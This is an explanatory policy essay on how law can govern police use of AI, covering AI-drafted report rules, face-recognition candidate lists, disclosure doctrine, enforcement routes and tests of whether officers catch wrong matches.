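Section 13663 of California's Penal Code, reproduced by FindLaw, has been in force since 1 January 2026. A police report written fully or partly by AI must name the program and carry a notice saying so. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the AI drew on.

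Utah's 2025 law requires a notice and the author's certification that they reviewed the report, but does not require police to keep the draft. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made each police agency publish the safeguards its software offered, such as a minimum amount of editing, and say whether officers could switch them off. A defence lawyer could then have found out whether the officer had to edit the draft at all. The state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but it failed in the House on 6 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

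A signature is weak evidence that an officer caught the errors in an AI-drafted report. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected prewritten reports containing deliberate mistakes. They missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were not working on real cases, so they might do better on duty. But a court cannot tell from a signature alone whether they did.

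### The drafts that Axon did not keep

The dispute over first drafts began with Draft One, a product of Axon, which also makes Tasers and body cameras. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a report for the officer to edit.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. The draft disappeared when the officer pasted the text into the police report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said in a public discussion that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

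Another Axon employee compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every draft typed on one. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors. The officer also signs to say that the text matches his recollection, but he may have read the software's version before trying to remember the incident himself, and only the draft would show what he had read.

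At a California legislative hearing described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), a healthcare worker testified that an AI system had called an HIV-positive patient an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles. If a similar false statement reached a police report and the draft had not been kept, the officer could blame the software, and the defence could not prove otherwise.

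The records that Axon did keep were hard to use. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports officers had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports by searching for the notice it required at the end of each one. Axon tracked which reports were written with Draft One, and exported the data for a Colorado department that could not isolate those reports.

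EFF argued that Draft One could not comply with California's bill, while the public defenders who sponsored the bill said that police would only have to adjust the software's settings. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (May 2026) now lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" in its contents, which suggests that departments can keep first drafts. This change came within months of California's law taking effect, so Axon probably left the feature out earlier for commercial rather than technical reasons.

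Even a first draft may not show where a claim came from. Officers can dictate or type extra facts for Draft One to work into the narrative. According to Axon's guide, the system does not store what they enter, although the audit trail shows that they entered something. California requires police to identify only the user and the footage. If a first draft states that Hale "matched the description of the burglar", a lawyer who has the draft could not tell whether the claim came from the recording, the officer's typed note or the language model.

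### Why the police objected

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents officers, told the legislature that a notice on every page would make honest reports look unreliable and give defence lawyers something to exploit. The release of the Arizona drunk-driving suspect supports this concern, though a saved first draft would have helped show which claims came from the trooper. Utah requires the notice but not the draft, so its officers are exposed to the same problem.

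The association also objected that the bill might cover spell-checkers, and that police could mistake a filing error for misconduct. The final law applies only to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or enhance an officer's dictated report. The association's president said that amendments had improved the bill, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Police chiefs also complained about the administrative burden. Staff time and training cost money, but storage should not cost much. The longest draft that Draft One offers is about 800 words, or roughly 5 kilobytes, so a million of them would take about 5 gigabytes.

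Automatic saving would largely deal with officers' fear of being punished for filing errors, because they would have nothing to file. Under the law, a draft is also not the officer's statement, so a lawyer cannot treat the software's mistakes as the officer's earlier claims.

Some prosecutors are warier of these tools than the police. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative produced with AI. Its memo cites a report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. Defence lawyers could raise an error like that for years afterwards, whenever the officer who signed the report testifies.

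### Recording any use of AI

The California and Utah laws don't help Hale, because they cover a face search only if a language model also drafts the report. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025), known as A9253, would require police to disclose in their report any use of AI in a criminal investigation, including face searches, risk scores and gunshot detection. On arrest, the report would go to the prosecutor and the person arrested. Police would also have to tell them within 20 days about any AI used after the arrest.

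The bill would have helped Lipps sooner than a trial would. If she had received the report on arrest, a lawyer could have learned at once that software had produced the lead, and might have asked for her bank records in the first week.

Its wording closely follows the approach of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school. The centre's *Police Disclosure of AI* offers a model statute for states and argues that prosecutors and defence lawyers can catch unreliable tools only if they know police used them. The centre's *Artificial intelligence disclosure and inventory* says explicit duties to inform defendants are rare.

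LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists the New York bill as not yet passed, with a reprint on 17 March 2026 as its last action. A matching bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2026), went to a committee in May. Both lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes them first.

| Law | Status | Does it cover the search that found Hale? | What police must record |
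| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | In force through national laws | Yes | Who consulted his data, when and with what justification |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 | Yes | That a search took place, plus system logs for at least six months |
| California, section 13663 | In force | No | For drafted reports: notice, first draft, user and footage |
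| Utah, 2025 law | In force | No | For AI-written records: notice and certification |
| New York, A9253 | Not passed | Yes | Name of the software and its role |

Even the New York bill would allow a record with little detail. It would require only the name of the AI and a "brief description" of its role, such as whether it generated a lead or helped to identify a suspect. The detective could comply by writing "Face search used to generate a lead". That record would leave out the other 19 people on the candidate list, including the man who came second with 90%.

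New York's bill would require more records when software drafts a report. The program would have to log every change made after the first draft, so a court could trace an officer's corrections. The bill would not give a court a similar record of an officer's decision to ignore a suspect the software suggested. An early version of California's law would also have identified anyone who changed a report, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

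### A minimum record for the burglary

A record that covered the detective's choices would need about nine fields.

| Field | Entry in Hale's case | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Detective's name, date, time, crime number and purpose | Whether the rules allowed the search |
| Image | The original still and the version she uploaded | Whether cropping or sharpening changed the face |
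| Software | Product, version, match setting, number of photographs searched | How many false matches to expect |
| Results | All 20 photographs in order, with scores | That the second man scored 90% |
| Comparison | Who compared the faces, and whether they knew the ranking or each other's view | Whether a second opinion was independent |
| Decision on each person | Hale: make inquiries. Second man: not examined. Others: dropped, with a code | Whether police considered anyone else |
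| Reason | One or two checkable sentences, with a timestamp | What persuaded her before she acted |
| Other evidence | Phone records, shift log, fingerprints, for or against | Whether the case depends on the match |
| Later changes | "Rejected, 5 March", sent to everyone who received the match | Whether colleagues acted on a dead lead |

The software could fill in the first four fields automatically. The image field needs both versions because officers sometimes alter or replace the image before searching. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University reported in 2019 that New York detectives with only a poor image of a beer thief searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, because they thought the thief looked like him. They made an arrest from the results.

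"Not examined" is the most useful entry for the defence and the one officers will least like to make. Without it, a blank beside the second man's name could mean either that the detective ruled him out or that she never looked into him.

Keeping the record harms the other people on the list, most of whom had nothing to do with the burglary. Some, like Hale, are in the database after an arrest that led nowhere, and a saved list links them to another crime. *Police AI Policies*, a model policy from the Policing Project, tells police to keep personal data for the shortest practicable period. Police could store the list only in the case file, bar its use in other inquiries, and delete it once any trial and appeal are over. Lawmakers would have to set a fixed time limit for burglaries that police never solve.

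### What prosecutors must hand over in America

The American duty to share evidence that helps the defence comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery in which a man died, but said his companion, Charles Boblit, had killed him. Prosecutors withheld a statement in which Boblit admitted the killing, although Brady's lawyer had asked for Boblit's statements. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith.

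In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) the Court added that prosecutors must find out what the police know. *Police AI Policies* notes that prosecutors often cannot tell that police used AI, particularly when it only produced a lead. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers who used face searches often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". That phrase gives a prosecutor little reason to ask for the list of possible matches the search returned.

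The list could help Hale at trial. If the second man lives two streets from the burgled house, Hale's lawyer can suggest that this man did it, or ask the detective why she never checked him. The list also weakens other evidence, such as the householder's choice of Hale from a line-up, which means much less when software has already selected him for his looks. Jurors who never hear about the software will give the householder's choice too much weight.

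A rejected suggestion can matter just as much. Suppose the police drop Hale and charge a man named Price. Price's lawyer would want to know that the software ranked Hale first and that the detective's only reason for dropping him was "Not him". If the reason was a door log that put Hale at work 100 miles away, the rejection would not help Price's defence.

*Brady* is a weak tool for obtaining the list, however, because the defence must show that the missing evidence was material, meaning that there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result. In 2015, undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought crack cocaine from a man and photographed him with a phone. A face search produced several candidates, including Willie Lynch, who said that the police had the wrong man. Lynch argued on appeal that he should have received the other candidates' photographs. In *Lynch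 v. State* (2018) the court rejected this argument because Lynch, who had never seen those photographs, could not show that any of them resembled the seller.

The duty also gives less protection to defendants who plead guilty, as the great majority of those convicted in America do. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that, before a defendant accepts a plea deal, prosecutors need not reveal evidence that only undermines their witnesses. A prosecutor could argue that this rule covers evidence of a face search's weaknesses.

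### *State v. Arteaga*

A New Jersey appeals court took a different approach in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police were investigating an armed robbery at a shop in West New York, New Jersey. The state's intelligence centre searched its photographs for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then asked the New York City police for help. Their face search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and witnesses picked him out of photo line-ups.

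Arteaga's lawyer asked for details of the software, its error rates, the images police had used, any edits to them, and the other candidates with their rankings. The trial judge refused. The appeals court reversed and ordered disclosure, reasoning that the defence needed the information to test a novel technology. It also accepted that the software's reliability was relevant to how thorough the investigation had been.

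The court ruled before any trial, so Arteaga did not have to prove that the missing material would have changed a verdict. This is why he succeeded where Lynch failed. Not requiring that proof is also the better rule for candidate lists, because nobody can judge whether a list would have helped the defence without reading it. The ruling binds only New Jersey's trial courts, and it cannot recover a list that the police have deleted. What a court should do in that case is a question of enforcement.

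### The English disclosure code

English law is better designed for this problem. The 1996 code of practice requires detectives to follow reasonable lines of inquiry and to record and retain any material that may be relevant to the investigation. It states expressly that negative information can be relevant, and gives the example of people at a scene who saw nothing unusual. A face search that did not find Hale, or a colleague's opinion that the faces differ, is also negative information.

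If Hale pleads not guilty, the police must list the material they do not plan to use as evidence, and the prosecutor must disclose anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or assisting the defence. This test is easier to meet than the one Lynch failed to meet, because the material need only be capable of helping the defence. If Hale is convicted and jailed, the police must keep the material at least until his release.

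The weak point in disclosure is the detective, who decides what material may be relevant and writes the description that the prosecutor reads. A description such as "facial recognition results" could cover one photograph or 20. The Attorney General's guidelines on disclosure already name types of material, such as crime reports, that prosecutors should presume they must disclose. Adding candidate lists and rejected matches to those types would take almost no effort.

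The code does much less for people who never face trial. Alvi Choudhury was released without charge, so he had no prosecution file to inspect. He could ask the police for his personal data, but they may withhold some of it to protect an investigation. A rule like New York's, which would give people the report when they are arrested, would help those in his position more.

### Secrecy

Disclosing Hale's candidate list would teach burglars nothing more useful than wearing a mask, since they already know about cameras. Police sometimes argue that disclosure would teach criminals how to avoid detection, but that is a poor reason to hide this list. American police made similar claims about devices that locate mobile phones, and signed agreements with the FBI not to reveal them. In 2014 Baltimore prosecutors withdrew evidence after a judge ordered a detective to explain how he had found a phone.

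The argument against disclosure is stronger when disclosure could put someone in danger. A risk assessment may contain a woman's own account of her partner's violence, and an intelligence file may help identify an informant. A watchlist may name people whom police are about to arrest.

Companies have a different concern, protecting their trade secrets. Most of what Hale's lawyer needs is not the company's secret, because the police ran the search and hold the image, the list and the scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition products, so the company can hardly claim that measuring errors would seriously harm its business. Only the source code is a serious trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court let a murder defendant's experts examine the code of a DNA program under an order that barred them from sharing it.

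For a face search, an expert would probably learn less from the code than from running the search again. The expert could use the original still instead of the sharpened one, or a different frame of the footage, to see whether Hale still came first. Police would need to keep the version of the software they used, which is another reason to record it.

A judge should settle these claims, because the police and the company both benefit from withholding the material. English law already requires a prosecutor who wants to withhold material that would help the defence, on public interest grounds, to ask a court. The House of Lords held in *R v H* (2004) that if the trial cannot be fair without the material, the prosecution must disclose it or drop the case. The judge can also order limited disclosure. Hale's lawyer might see all 20 photographs and scores but be told only the second man's name,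 on condition that the lawyer uses it only for the defence.

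## How can these rules be enforced?

A judge, a police supervisor or a regulator can enforce a rule on AI suggestions only after learning that an officer broke it. Almost every way of enforcing these rules deals with officers who acted on a bad suggestion, and few help the victim of a crime when an officer rejected a good one.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can lead to | Where it usually fails |
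| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excluding evidence | The defendant | A trial without what the police found | The police found nothing, or the defendant pleads guilty |
| Damages | The person arrested | Money, and sometimes a change of policy | The officer has immunity or a legal defence |
| Discipline | The police force | A warning, demotion or dismissal | Supervisors do not notice the breach, or tolerate it |
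| Prosecution | A prosecutor | A fine or jail | Prosecutors work closely with the police and rarely hear of a breach |
| Regulation | A regulator, sometimes after a complaint | Orders to change or stop, and fines | Inspectors look at policies and records, not at how well officers check |

### Excluding the evidence: *Tolbert*

American courts can bar prosecutors from using evidence that police found through an unconstitutional search. The Supreme Court extended this rule to state courts in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). The Cleveland case of Qeyeon Tolbert tests what happens when an officer does not tell the judge that software supplied the suspect's name.

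On 14 February 2024 a gunman fatally shot a man on a Cleveland street. City cameras filmed the shooting, but not clearly enough to identify the gunman. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera on the same street saw a man whose build, hair, clothes and walk resembled the gunman's. He went into a shop, and they sent stills from the shop's cameras to a regional intelligence centre, which searched them with Clearview AI. The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025).

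The centre warned in its report that its results were only leads. The detective wrote in the search warrant application that police had "received an identification", and did not mention the software, the warning or the photographs of other people. Officers found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in Tolbert's apartment. The gunman had worn dark Adidas clothing.

In January 2025 the trial judge excluded all evidence from the search, comparing the intelligence centre to an anonymous informant. Prosecutors said he had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge", The Record reported. Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals reversed the decision that September because the judge had skipped two questions from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). The first was whether the detective made a false statement, which can include a misleading omission, knowingly or with reckless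 disregard for the truth. If so, the second was whether the rest still showed probable cause once the false part was removed, in which case the evidence would stay in even if the detective had lied.

The trial judge evidently excluded the evidence again, since prosecutors appealed a second time and *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) defends the exclusion. The appeal was undecided when the ACLU filed the brief in April 2026.

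The second *Franks* question may decide the case. Without the "identification", the application still said that the gunman had run towards 403 East 152nd Street and that a similar-looking man had since gone in and out of the building. It did not explain why police wanted to search Apartment 1. According to a police report, the building's front door opens straight into that apartment, but the report is dated the day after the judge signed the warrant.

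The face search probably identified the man in the shop correctly. Police say Tolbert's parole address was the building they were already watching, though his lawyers dispute what the records showed. If police are right, this strongly supports the match, because a stranger picked by mistake would be very unlikely to live there. But the search could only identify the man in the shop. The claim that he was the gunman depended on the detectives' own comparison of two videos, and the judge needed to know that too.

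The intelligence centre may have encouraged the omission. It warned that the results could not be used in "any court filing", so a detective who wanted to obey had a reason not to mention them. Virginia's 2022 law on facial recognition has a similar weakness. It forbids police to include a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause, so an officer can comply by hiding the search. A better rule would require the application to disclose the search and the other candidates, and would forbid the judge to count the match towards probable cause.

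Excluding evidence doesn't help an innocent person when a search finds nothing. If the detective searched Hale's house unlawfully and found no evidence, Hale would have to sue. Exclusion also helps English defendants less. Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act lets a judge exclude evidence that would make the trial unfair, but judges usually admit a gun or stolen goods even after an unlawful search.

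### When the police have deleted the list

A court can order prosecutors to disclose a candidate list, as *Arteaga* showed. New Jersey's highest court partly upheld a similar order in June 2026 in *State v. Miles*, a murder case. According to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026), prosecutors must name the software and its manufacturer and hand over the original photograph and public information about error rates, but they do not normally have to produce the source code. Police had run two searches for Tybear Miles. One ranked him eighth out of ten, and the top five results in the other were all pictures of him. If police had kept only the second search, the case against him would have looked much stronger than it was.

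No order can recover a list that the police have already deleted. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have cleared Larry Youngblood, who was accused of assaulting a child. The Supreme Court held that losing evidence that might have been useful does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. Youngblood went to prison, and DNA tests cleared him in 2000. English courts can stop a prosecution when lost evidence makes a fair trial impossible, but they rarely do so.

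A legislature could instead set a fixed rule that if police cannot produce the list, prosecutors cannot use any line-up that followed the search, because the defence would need the list to challenge the witness's choice. Hale's lawyer would not have to prove bad faith, and forces would have a strong reason to save every list automatically.

### Suing after a wrongful arrest

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit shows how someone can overcome an American officer's main defence. In August 2024 a man tried to pass a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A face search led the detective to a police photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. According to Diario Judicial, the detective swore that he had found the photograph with investigative tools and that it matched the footage. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped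 the charges in May, after he showed that he had been working in Nebraska when the cheque was presented.

The detective claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Claimants usually need an earlier case with similar facts, and the detective said that no court had yet forbidden arrests based only on a face match. Judge Meredith answered that earlier decisions already prohibited officers from relying on untrustworthy evidence for probable cause and from obtaining arrests with recklessly false statements. He also thought the conduct was so obviously unlawful that Osorio did not need a precedent. He gave the example of a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank, and then tells a judge that he used investigative tools.

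The police department's policy also weakened the detective's defense. It gave Osorio no right to sue, but the judge treated it as a warning that the detective had ignored. A force that writes a clear rule therefore makes it easier for a court to find that an officer was reckless. But the ruling is preliminary, and the detective could still receive immunity after both sides exchange evidence.

Osorio's case was unusually one-sided, because the detective had no other evidence and the two men looked different. An officer who adds a line-up is much safer from liability. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face match and a line-up. A federal judge ruled for the detective in August 2025, even though she wrote, in a passage the ACLU quotes, that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable". Law360's *Mich. Judge Tosses Exonerated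 Man's Civil Rights Suit* (2026) describes a Michigan case without facial recognition in which a man spent about six years in prison for a robbery. The clerk had first picked someone else from the photographs, but DNA linked the man to items found near the shop. The detective received immunity because the man could not cite a precedent condemning the detective's conduct.

After a face match, a line-up may do little to show whether Hale is the burglar, but it may do a lot to protect the detective who arrests him. Legislators could correct this by stating in the statute that a line-up based on a match does not count towards probable cause.

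Suing the city is also difficult. American cities are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation, so a city with a good written policy can blame the officer who ignored it. Angela Lipps filed a $10 million claim against Fargo and one of its detectives on 15 September 2026 (Agraz, 2026, *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*). To win against the city, she will probably have to show that its police routinely relied on matches or that it failed to train them.

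In ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon asks a Florida court for money and a permanent injunction, which would control what the police do in future. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused an injunction to a man whom police had choked, because he could not show that they were likely to do it to him again. Dillon may face the same objection. A settlement avoids this problem. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, for example, gave other residents protections that a payment alone would not have.

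In England, police officers have no qualified immunity. Once a claimant shows that police detained him, the police must prove that the detention was lawful, and the chief constable pays if they fail. *Hough* makes this easier to prove when the officer relied on a computer. Alvi Choudhury's claim against two forces may show how far *Hough* protects officers who relied on a face match.

### The victim whose case went nowhere

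If the detective wrongly drops Hale, neither excluding evidence nor paying damages helps the householder. There is no trial at which to exclude evidence, and nobody has unlawfully detained the householder. English courts have generally refused to let victims sue the police for investigating badly. In *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (1988), the mother of a student murdered by the serial killer Peter Sutcliffe lost her claim that police should have caught him sooner.

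Human rights law makes an exception for the worst cases, which would not usually include a burglary. Two women whom the London taxi driver John Worboys had attacked won damages in 2014 because serious failures in the police investigation had breached their right to protection from inhuman treatment. The Supreme Court dismissed the police's appeal in 2018.

Victims in England can also ask the police to review a decision not to prosecute. That scheme covers suspects whom police have interviewed under caution, so the householder could not ask for a review of the detective's decision to drop Hale without speaking to him. A force could extend the scheme to rejected AI suggestions without revealing anyone's name. Police would tell the householder only that they had closed a lead, and a second detective would read the file.

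### Supervisors and software locks

A sergeant can stop an arrest before it happens, which a court usually cannot. But a sergeant who sees the words "investigative tools" in Hale's file will not know there is anything to check. The officer seeking approval should have to state on the form whether software proposed the person, and a false answer should be a disciplinary offence.

Supervisors also need to read a random sample of the notes in which officers give their reasons, covering both accepted and rejected matches. They should do this without knowing what happened next, because any reason for arresting Hale will look convincing to someone who knows that he confessed. If British forces reviewed one in 20 of their 25,000 monthly face searches and spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 208 hours a month, which one or two full-time supervisors could do for the whole country.

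Software can enforce a simpler rule by keeping an arrest form locked until the detective has filled in the field for other evidence. A busy officer could get past this by typing a full stop, so the program could require a link to an item in the evidence log, such as Hale's phone records, and reject a line-up as the only item. No program can judge whether the phone records are good evidence. The program also needs an override, since an officer may have to arrest someone at once, and the force should count how often each team uses it.

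Discipline works only if the force wants its rule obeyed. In England and Wales, a misconduct panel can warn, demote or dismiss an officer. It should treat a detective who lied about a search or skipped a compulsory check much more severely than one who made an honest mistake comparing faces. Otherwise officers will write as little as they can, as the jail staff described by Fleming and Broaddus did.

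### Criminal penalties

A 2022 Virginia law makes some misuse of facial recognition a crime. An operator in a local police department who breaks the department's policy, or runs a search for an unauthorised purpose, commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $500, and must retrain before using the system again. A second offence is punishable by up to a year in jail, and the department must dismiss the operator.

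The penalty suits an operator who looks up a neighbour or a former girlfriend better than it suits a case like Osorio's. The law punishes "operators", so a detective who asked a colleague to run the search and then arrested the wrong man could argue that it did not apply to him. Breaching department policy is a crime, but departments write the policies, so a cautious chief has a reason to keep them vague. A prosecutor who depends on the same officers as witnesses may prefer not to bring the case.

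Legislators could create a narrow offence of deliberately concealing an AI suggestion from a judge or the defence. It would not frighten officers who made honest mistakes, and prosecutors could often prove it with little more than the search log and the warrant application.

### Britain's regulators

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited five police forces in reviews published in August 2026. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was inconsistent and that the forces needed better senior oversight, training, record-keeping and checks for accuracy and bias. The ICO also wanted forces to take images for later searches only from appropriate sources and to delete them on time. That matters to Hale, whose photograph is still on file four years after an arrest that led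 to no charge.

The ICO's audit recommendations do not bind a police force, but the ICO can issue a notice ordering the force to stop using personal data in a particular way, or fine it up to £17.5 million. It has generally preferred to reprimand public bodies, partly because fining a police force takes money from the public the force serves. A force can also pause a system voluntarily, as Essex Police did with live facial recognition in 2026.

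On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the watchdog "could potentially stop forces from using them", but later explains that in extreme cases it could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction. The order to stop would therefore come from a judge rather than the watchdog. Going to court gives the force a fair hearing, but it is slower than a direct order, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can already issue without first going to a judge.

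The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, and the government would consult it on a legal code that all forces must follow. These proposals still need legislation. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office currently oversees part of this field, welcomed them but listed what was missing. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks which rules Parliament will put in the Act and which in the code, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. Webster also wants it to have powers of audit and inspection. He had watched police use live cameras and seen that practice differed between forces.

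The code would be the natural place for rules on rejecting a match, recording it and giving reasons. The watchdog would also need the power to open individual case files, because a detective can ignore even an excellent policy like the one Florence had.

### Supervision under the AI Act

EU countries must appoint authorities to supervise high-risk AI systems. For police systems, these will generally be data protection regulators or similarly independent bodies. They can demand documents and logs, and order a supplier to correct a system or take it off the market. Someone in Hale's position could complain to them, but they would not decide whether he should receive compensation.

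Under the EU AI Act, breaching the human oversight duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. For practices the Act bans outright, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a government could exempt its police. The regulator would then have to rely on orders and publicity, though the company that sold the software would still face a fine. The oversight duties do not apply until December 2027, so regulators cannot yet enforce them.

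The Act also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights ask for technical tests of a system when the documents are not enough. Those tests would measure how often the software gets a face wrong, but not how often detectives notice the error. The British plan has the same gap, because the Home Office promises independent tests of the software for bias but mentions no tests of the officers who check its matches.

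### Finding out whether officers really check

The *acceptance rate*, the share of AI suggestions that officers follow, is the easiest figure to collect and among the easiest to misread. Suppose two officers each receive 100 matches, ten of them wrong.

| | First officer | Second officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong matches rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Right matches rejected | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
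| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |

Two officers can accept the same share of AI matches even if one rejects only the wrong matches and the other accepts every wrong match and rejects ten correct ones. An inspector who looked only at acceptance rates would think them equally careful.

To tell them apart, the inspector needs cases whose answers are known. Airport security has done this for years, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. A police inspector could slip matches known to be wrong into a detective's ordinary work and count how many she rejects.

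Suppose officers in one force receive 60 known-wrong matches and reject 15. Their *catch rate* is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%, so three in four wrong matches got past them. Because 60 cases are only a sample, the true rate could be higher or lower. A common method, the Wilson interval, gives a range from the observed rate *p*, the number of cases *n* and a constant *z*, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

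With *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 60, this becomes (0.282 ± 0.114) ÷ 1.064, a range of about 16% to 37%. If the force receives 200 wrong matches a year and its officers check real matches as they checked the test ones, they will accept about 150 of them, plausibly between 126 and 168. Even 126 would be a strong reason not to treat an officer's agreement as a safeguard.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues asked people to find a face in candidate lists that software had drawn from real passport photographs. They were wrong more than half the time, and passport officers did no better than students. Specialist examiners were right about 20 percentage points more often, which suggests that police forces should send matches to trained specialists before a detective sees them.

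The test must also include matches known to be right, because otherwise an officer could score 100% by rejecting everything. If the same officers also rejected 15 of 60 correct matches, they would be rejecting right and wrong matches at the same 25% rate, and their decisions would not help distinguish the two.

The share of wrong cases in a test also affects the result. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a hidden object. The volunteers missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Officers who rarely see a wrong alert may likewise stop noticing them, so a test in which half the alerts are wrong could make them look more careful than they are. In Western Australia, only 3% of live alerts were wrong. At that rate, it would take 2,000 alerts to include 60 wrong ones. The whole Australian trial produced only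 292 alerts, so a regulator would have to pool results from several forces or accept a much rougher estimate.

Checking whether training works takes even more cases. If officers caught 25% of wrong matches before a course and 40% (24 of 60) after it, chance could explain the difference. The force would need about 150 wrong matches before the course and another 150 after it to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

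Small samples are even less reliable for judging individual officers. An officer who caught two of ten wrong matches could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%, so a force should use such a result to offer training, not to punish.

The tests must never lead police to someone who has not agreed to take part. Inspectors could use photographs of volunteers and mark each test in the system so that it stops before an officer contacts an employer or applies for a warrant. Officers should know that tests happen but not which matches are tests. Officers who approve a false match should find out soon afterwards, while they still remember why they believed it.

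Detectives do more than compare faces, so some test files should contain an alibi that one simple inquiry would reveal, such as a shift rota showing that the matched volunteer was at work. An officer who misses a small difference between two similar faces can still protect an innocent person by checking the rota.
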